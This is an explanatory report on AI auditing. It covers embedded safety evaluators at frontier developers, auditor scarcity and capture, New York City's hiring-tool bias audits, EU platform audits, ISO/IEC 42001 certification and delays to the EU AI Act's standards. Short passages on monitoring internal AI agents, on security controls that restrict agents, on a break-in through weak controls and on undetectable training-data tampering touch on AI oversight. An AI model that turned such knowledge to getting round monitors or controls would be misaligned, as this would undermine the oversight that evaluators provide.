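A few days after the chief executives' promises, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions: independent evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

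METR and Transluce do well on independence because neither takes payment from OpenAI for its assessment, and Transluce keeps editorial control. Goodfire's independence is doubtful. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its findings are best read as those of a close partner.

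OpenAI has done more than Anthropic to bring in different viewpoints, since it chose four organisations while Anthropic has given its deepest access to one. Anthropic does better on the other conditions that can be compared. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Anthropic's narrow redactions seem close to this. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator might discover. Transluce's announcement does not mention protection from retaliation, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.

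Charnock and colleagues organise their proposals around seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish and whom they can alert. They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. Together, OpenAI's assessors cover alignment well and monitoring in part. None of them focuses mainly on security controls, though weak controls allowed July's break-in.

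Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and accept periodic visits only as a temporary substitute. Anthropic's arrangement is ongoing, but a six-week pilot at OpenAI could begin and end between two major releases. Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. The study also recommends that a company give reasons when it refuses a request for information. Transluce has no such guarantee, but it will publish a list of its requests and the ones OpenAI refused.

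OpenAI comes closer to the proposals on whom evaluators can alert. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues consider this committee a suitable place to raise serious concerns. They would eventually add a government body for particularly serious problems that the company fails to resolve.

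By these measures, METR's access at Anthropic is roughly AAL-2, and Apollo's four months of work at OpenAI come fairly close. Transluce's pilot is as long as an AAL-1 audit but has deeper access in places. Even if METR worked at Anthropic for years, its work would not reach AAL-3 without compute accounting, white-box access to every model and additional auditors. Brundage and colleagues were therefore only a few months too optimistic about AAL-2, at least for the companies most willing to cooperate. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely.

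### How many auditors there are

A rough estimate suggests that there are far too few embedded evaluators for the companies that would need them. If D developers each need continuous assessment in A areas, and each area takes P people, then

people needed = D × A × P

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Auditing all twelve in the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend would take 216 people, assuming a separate team of six, the size of Apollo's, for each area at each company. If one team could cover all three areas at a company, the number would fall to 72.

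Current arrangements supply much less. METR's six people at Anthropic provide six person-years of work a year if all of them stay full time. Apollo's six people add two over four months. If Transluce sends six people, they add about 0.7 over six weeks, and if METR's work at OpenAI is as large as Apollo's, it adds another two. The total is then about 11 person-years, all of it at two companies, or between 5% and 15% of what the twelve companies would need.

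The team sizes for Transluce and for METR at OpenAI are guesses, and a small developer may not need six people. The field also includes other testing and safety groups, such as SecureBio, FAR.AI and Vals AI, whose leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. But even if the number of embedded evaluators tripled, it would be less than half of the smaller estimate.

Auditors may find it easier to raise money than to recruit staff. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, enough for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, though it will also spend the money on research and other projects. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-release tests and research to supply embedded teams. They expect growing demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, but the pilots at OpenAI will finish long before newly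 trained specialists could take over.

### Capture, redaction and scarce expertise

People who work beside a company's staff, and who need its permission to return, may become reluctant to criticise it. METR felt some of this pressure during the Hugging Face investigation. It knew that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and says this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

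Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They propose disclosing financial ties, limiting staff moves between auditors and developers, and arranging payment so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. American law already imposes a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

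These remedies do more to reduce auditors' dependence on developers for money than for access. METR can refuse payment and raise funds elsewhere, but it cannot get access to OpenAI without the company's permission. A company that disliked one evaluator's report could choose another next time. Using several evaluators helps, because a company would find it harder to explain why it had dropped all of them. A legal right of entry, which bank examiners have, would help more. Cooling-off rules may also deter specialists from auditing by closing off their next job, and there are already too few specialists.

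Critics of redaction argue that readers cannot judge evidence they cannot see. Anthropic, whose terms are relatively generous, still removed a great deal from METR's October 2026 study of its research. Defenders reply that some secrets deserve protection, and that evaluators can say when a redaction affects their conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to do so. This is a substantial safeguard because it tells readers when something important is missing, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what matters.

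Letting developers withdraw from an evaluation before publication would do more damage than most redactions. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could allow this as one way to reduce a developer's reputational risk. Suppose ten companies undergo audits, five do badly, and three of those five withdraw. The public would see five good reports and two bad ones, and would think the industry safer than it is, even if every published report were accurate.

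Expertise is scarce, so if auditing grows quickly, some new auditors will lack the skill to challenge a developer's engineers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, so that no single organisation has to master security, biology and machine learning. Shared contract templates and methods could save time. Developers could also draw on experienced auditors, such as Chiodo, who are not part of the organisations now working at OpenAI and Anthropic.

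AI can help a small team do more. With it, three people finished the Hugging Face investigation in a month, which they could not have done otherwise. But METR found its AI analysts less reliable than a reasonable human researcher with enough time. An audit firm that relied on AI analysts to take on more clients would need to measure how often they miss or misread evidence. It could hide known problems in a sample of logs and count how many the AI finds. The firm could then tell readers how much confidence to place in a finding that nothing was wrong.

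## Mandatory and commercial audits of everyday AI systems

Frontier developers can still decide whether to give auditors access, but a law requires some users of everyday AI to have an audit every year. Most deployed AI is of this everyday kind, such as software that ranks job applicants, orders posts in a news feed or recommends a decision to an official. These systems are often easier to test than a frontier model, so they are a good case for finding out whether making audits compulsory is enough to make them effective.

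### New York City's bias audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

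The Council passed the law on 10 November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) drafted its rules twice, held two public hearings and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, almost 20 months after the vote.

The audit centres on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and the software picks 170 for interview.

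| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 45% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.89. It also selects 45% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. An auditor who checked only sex and race separately would miss that Black women are selected at little more than half the rate of the most successful groups.

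Under the convention known as the four-fifths rule, American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer does not have to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some tools score applicants and leave the selection to a recruiter. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.0. But if the recruiter interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are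 men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11.

Audits may also reveal least about the smallest minorities, because an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example in DCWP's rules, Native American women are the only one of 14 combined categories with an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The auditor could omit them because they account for only 17 of the 2,571 applicants. The exemption has a statistical reason, since selecting one more of those 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

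The rules also leave much of the auditor's work undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor gets access to the software, or how to interpret the evidence. DCWP does not approve auditors, set a standard for statistical significance or specify requirements for test data. It says this leaves room for best practice to develop. Auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, adds checks on governance and risk assessment to the required calculations. But a firm that offers only the calculations also meets the legal requirements, and probably charges less.

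### What happened when people looked for the audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

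The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check such claims, so they cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

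The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept them private. *Auditing Work*, by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, draws on insider accounts from 16 experts and practitioners. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

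An employer has good reason to withhold a low ratio. Publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while withholding it risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and only if somebody notices. This resembles the selective withdrawal that could distort voluntary audits of frontier developers, except that here the law requires publication.

Two years later, the New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law. The audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the procedures, phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints and rechecked DCWP's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer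 suspected of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026).

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and the data used. Nobody has established how many of these were actual violations. The comparison also doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, because all 32 companies had been identified as having published something. It does show that the regulator could miss defects in a published audit.

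Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the agency no authority to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did. With so few complaints getting through, the agency had little means of finding violations. DCWP accepted ten of the review's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

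According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, and a new research and analytics division, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from federal consumer protection, has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. These changes address the shortage of capacity, but the definition of a covered tool still lets employers decide whether theirs qualify. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

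### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids that problem. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission publicly names these services, so anyone can check which companies must be audited.

Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the platform met its obligations. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that a report with any opinion other than "positive" must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform must then take the necessary steps to carry them out, according to *The EU Digital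 Services Act* (2025). A New York employer with a poor impact ratio has no comparable duty.

An audit opinion is more informative for some DSA obligations than for others. The law requires a platform to offer at least one version of its recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor can test this by opening an account, finding the setting and checking whether the feed changes. Platforms must also "diligently" identify the systemic risks of their services and take measures against them. The law sets no numerical threshold for diligence, so the auditor has to choose a standard or accept one from the platform. Two firms could therefore examine the same recommendation system and reach different opinions without either making a mistake.

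Sampling is also difficult. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines the role of sampling and legal content analysis in these audits. An auditor might want to know what share of illegal posts a platform removes. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten illegal posts, too few to distinguish reliably between a platform that removes 70% of them and one that removes 90%. A larger sample requires more people who can judge whether a post is illegal, in many languages and under the laws of 27 countries.

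*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied four first-round reports totalling about 180 pages, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It argues for adding algorithmic audits, which test how a platform's software behaves. These would help most with recommendation systems, where even an accurate written policy can give little idea of what a teenager sees after an hour of scrolling. Someone would still have to set the missing standard for how much harmful material in a feed is too much.

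Annual audits also look backwards. YouTube's first one covered 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, and a platform can change its recommendation system many times in nine months. Britain's Online Safety Act allows a more targeted check. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that Ofcom, the communications regulator, can call for a report by a "skilled person" to help it investigate a possible breach or understand a particular risk. Because this report addresses the regulator's question, it is less likely to spend effort on duties that nobody doubts the company meets. However, a yearly audit can examine companies that regulators don't suspect.

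### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate verifies

Companies also buy assurance when no law requires it, often because customers ask for it. One common form is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews that an organisation uses to control its work on AI.

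A certification body first reads the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. At a hiring software vendor, auditors might ask who approves a new version, look for the assessment of how the software could affect applicants, and trace one complaint from receipt to resolution. The standard lists controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

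The certificate confirms that the company has such a system and uses it within a stated scope, but not that any product is accurate, fair or lawful. The vendor whose software selected Black women at 0.6 times the rate of the most-selected group could qualify if it had measured the disparity, followed its own procedure for responding and recorded the decision. A customer may also assume that the certificate covers the whole company when it covers only one department or product line.

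There is still a good argument for checking how a company works. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, recommend auditing the process as well as the product, as regulators do for medicines and nuclear power, because some faults can't be seen in the finished system. For example, attackers can tamper with training data in ways that later tests fail to detect. A sound procedure for retesting also remains useful when a tool is updated, while the results of a bias audit may no longer apply. A buyer who wants to know whether a tool is fair needs evidence about both the company's process and the tool itself, and the certificate covers only the process.

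In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify against the standard. Certifiers had already been issuing certificates for more than a year.

### The size and skills of the assurance market

Britain has the most detailed official figures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance goods and services, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies, accountants and AI developers that offered it alongside other work.

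This is a large workforce compared with the handful of people embedded at frontier developers. But the figures cover software tools, advice and training as well as audits, so they do not show how many people can independently test a hiring model. In September 2025 the same department named quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. It planned a group of professional and standards bodies to draw up a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying or registering assurance professionals. Until such a scheme exists, buyers have no simple way to tell whether an auditor is competent.

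Software can help the available auditors do more. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the audit company Eticas, built a tool that automates the tests required in New York. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they identify the data requirements, the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data as problems. Once a program can do the arithmetic in seconds, auditors add most of their value by checking whether the data describe the real applicants. The city's rules specify this part of the audit least. Eticas sells audits and would benefit from more demanding rules, but the Comptroller's staff also found faults in data and methods.

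### Why some audits change practice

The strongest evidence on this question comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, economists led by Esther Duflo studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

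New York's law lacks most of those features. Auditors may not hold a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the client still chooses and pays them, nobody routinely repeats their calculations, and the law sets no limit on the result. The DSA gives audits stronger consequences, because an unfavourable opinion leads to recommendations that the platform must act on, but platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to set and update audit standards, like those in accounting. A board could supply the missing criteria for both kinds of audit, but someone would still have to repeat a sample of the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

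Publishing an audit can prompt change without legal force when the auditor controls publication. Gender Shades was published by its own researchers, and its results led IBM to update its systems. In New York, employers control publication, and the job seekers who are supposed to act on the results rarely find them. Cornell students usually could not find an audit within half an hour, and none of the reports they found had enough explanation to help an applicant decide. A public register of every audit would make audits easy to find at little cost.

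Local Law 144 changed some behaviour. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and no law requires an audit of them. The law also led companies to publish figures about commercial hiring tools that did not exist before, and it gave other governments a working example to learn from.

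A binding minimum ratio would give the audits more force, but it would also give employers more reason to claim that the law does not cover them and auditors more reason to report a ratio just above the minimum, such as 0.81. In Gujarat the limit already existed, but auditors reported honestly on whether plants met it only after the plants stopped choosing and paying them.

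## How technical standards are made and why they run late

In most industries, technical standards bodies set the limits that auditors check, by bringing experts together to agree on definitions, tests and procedures. The EU built its AI Act around such standards. Nearly all of them are late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules that depend on them.

### From request to citation

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. For example, it requires the data behind a hiring tool to be sufficiently representative but does not specify how to measure that.

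The Commission begins with a standardisation request, or mandate, which lists the legal requirements the standards must cover and sets a deadline. It sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Experts join through their national organisation and draft the text in working groups. They have to reach consensus, which means they must try to settle serious objections instead of simply outvoting them, but they don't need unanimity.

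CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a standards organisation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The experts go through the comments, the national organisations hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

Publishing a standard does not by itself give it legal effect. The European Commission described the next stage in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Officials check the standard against a list of criteria, such as that it should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's record of legislation. A member state or the European Parliament can later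 object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. For example, if a hiring tool's vendor follows a cited standard on logging, a regulator who doubts that the tool keeps adequate records has to prove that the logs fall short of the law. Without a standard, the vendor has to devise its own method and defend it. Standards are voluntary, so a vendor may do this even when one exists, but small firms can seldom afford the engineers and lawyers.

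### How the AI Act's standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards, due by April 2025, in ten areas: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the committee missed that deadline and also missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June.

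In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. A draft approved at public enquiry would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

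So far one standard has completed the process. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must run. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The citation came 41 months after the original request.

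CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026. A Slovenian edition of its logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is dated July ("pr" marks a draft). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the other main drafts as under development that month. As of the Research Service's 21 October update, EN 18286 was still the only one of these standards that the Commission had cited.

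| Subject | Number | Latest stage on record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry, May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft in national circulation, July |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
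| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

A vendor of hiring software can therefore use a cited standard to organise its quality management, but not to measure bias or decide whether its data are good enough. Several of the missing standards are expected in April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which summarises reporting by the news site Euractiv.

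### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have tied the starting date to the standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, providers of standalone systems, such as hiring software, would have had six months to comply, and providers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, would have had twelve. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the proposal also set final dates of 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, whether or not the standards were ready.

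Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the two dates and dropped the link to the standards. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) reports that they reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The deal delayed the rules for standalone systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

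The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of the EU (2026) followed on 29 June. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original rules for standalone systems would have applied.

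The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delayed standards and to the slow creation of national authorities and of arrangements for assessing conformity. Hogan Lovells adds that the EU was under considerable geopolitical pressure to reduce the burden on technology companies. Even if the standards had been on time, there might therefore still have been a postponement, though perhaps a shorter one.

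Fixed dates remove the incentive for companies to draft standards slowly. Under the Commission's proposal, companies that took part in drafting could have gained time that way, at least until the final dates. Now a late standard mainly hurts the companies that want to use it. But the new schedule is tight. The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long to cite standards that arrive at the end of April 2027, it will cite them in early August. That would leave vendors of standalone systems four months to adapt, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

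### Why the drafts are late

The committee was slow by the Commission's timetable but not by the usual pace of standards work. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* includes a slide on how to build solid standards in two years instead of three to five. At 41 months, EN 18286 falls within that range. International bodies plan for similar periods. In April 2026 ISO (2026) listed a new standard for describing AI systems with a 36-month schedule, and its earlier AI risk management standard took longer. The April 2025 deadline allowed only 23 months for standards in ten areas.

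Skilled people are scarce. In its slides, the committee asks for people who can write and people who can build consensus. By April 2025 the workload was heavy enough that JTC 21 had a health and safety paper with advice on managing stress, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025). Public money helps only a little. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all of information technology, or roughly €7,800 each. The October 2025 measures relied on a few already active experts doing more and added no new ones.

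Consensus takes time even when everyone cooperates. If a draft receives 1,500 comments at public enquiry and the experts discuss each one for five minutes, they need 125 hours, or about 21 weeks at six hours a week. One contested definition can take up several meetings. In late 2025 the committee set strict time limits on this stage, which make the schedule more predictable but leave less time for the hardest comments.

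Some of the science is also unsettled. A standard for bias has to settle how to measure it and perhaps how much is acceptable, and researchers do not agree on general answers. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that agreement was hardest to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The order of completion fits this explanation, since the first standard to be finished concerns a company's procedures. But the logging standard is also unfinished, and it needs little new science because it can list the events that a system must record, so unsettled science cannot explain the whole delay.

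The law itself caused further delay. The Commission sent its request 14 months before the EU published the final AI Act, so the experts spent more than half of the original period working towards a text that could still change. The Act also set requirements for which no suitable standard existed. The Commission asked for a new standard on quality management because it found that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, differed fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and overall objective. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that in 2024 the committee also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. This gave the committee more control over the text but also meant it had more to write.

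ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standardisation and takes part in the committee, accepts that the subject is complex but also blames the delay on inefficient management and "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the working documents are confidential. The timetable is still the clearest cause of the delay. Better management and more experts might have saved months, but the Commission had asked for the standards in at least a third less time than such work usually takes.

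### Shortcut, postpone or go ahead without standards

Several members of the committee warned that the October 2025 measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to CMS. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see each draft and that public enquiry remains open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, since a few people usually write a first draft faster than many.

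Skipping the formal vote is riskier because errors found during the enquiry can remain in the published standard. Suppose a statistician points out during the enquiry that a bias test fails for small groups. If the national organisations approve the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC can publish it and leave the correction to the next version. If the Commission then cites the standard, vendors that use the faulty test will gain the presumption of conformity until the standard is replaced. The Commission's own review is the main safeguard, but it would have to catch the fault under the same time pressure.

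ANEC and BEUC, two European consumer organisations, opposed postponing the law. ANEC argued that harmonised standards are voluntary aids and not a precondition for legal duties, that the risks to consumers already exist, and that companies are used to working under rules while standards develop. Business groups wanted more time. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, asked for a full year after the standards are in place. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the starting date tied to standards and official guidance.

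ANEC is right about the law, since nothing in the AI Act makes a company's duties depend on a standard. Its argument is also strong for duties that any competent firm can carry out now, such as keeping records or assigning a person to oversee the system. The argument is weaker where a company would have to guess which measurement a regulator will accept. A large vendor can pay for a defensible guess, while a small one might leave the market. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules as a block, but the EU could have started the clearer duties on time and postponed only those that need new measurements.

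The Commission can also fill gaps itself, either with common specifications, which are technical requirements used when standards are missing or inadequate, or with non-binding guidelines. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to adopt common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. According to CADE, it was preparing guidelines instead. Guidelines are quicker to write and easier to correct, but they cannot give companies a presumption of conformity.

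### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations made public, and it wants consultants to name their clients.

The Commission answered that standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission has no official statistics and the membership list shows only which national organisation appointed each expert. An expert counted as independent may be a consultant for a technology company. Even an accurate headcount would not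 measure influence, because a company that pays an employee to attend every meeting can shape a text more than a charity that sends someone occasionally.

Civil society has a real role. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives the four main organisations for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment about €4.2 million a year in total, but that has to cover every field of standardisation. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's economic and social advisory committee, calls for more funding and simpler access.

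The dispute over secrecy is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission says this applies only after a standard is cited, and that releasing earlier material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. But by the time a standard is cited, the choices in it have been made. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing participants' affiliations would take little time and would let outsiders check the claim that industry dominates the process.

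### Faster instruments

Other documents do some of the same work more quickly, usually with less legal force.

| Instrument | Start and finish | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Commission request, May 2023; citation, October 2026 | 41 months | Presumption of conformity with EU law |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Order from Congress, January 2021; publication, January 2023 | About 25 months | Voluntary; some laws refer to it |
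| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Opening meeting, September 2024; publication, July 2025 | Just over 9 months | Recognised way to show compliance; no presumption |
| Frontier Model Forum's technical reports | Several during 2025 | Months | None |

NIST wrote its framework after public consultations, workshops and two full drafts. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that used it for a hiring tool would assign responsibility, describe who could be harmed, choose and run tests, and act on the results. NIST finished sooner partly because it controlled the text itself and did not have to set pass marks. An organisation following the framework is expected to measure bias but chooses the measure itself. The framework's authority has grown since publication because lawmakers can refer to it. A Texas law of 2025, for example,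 lets a company defend itself by showing that it complied with NIST's later supplement on generative AI.

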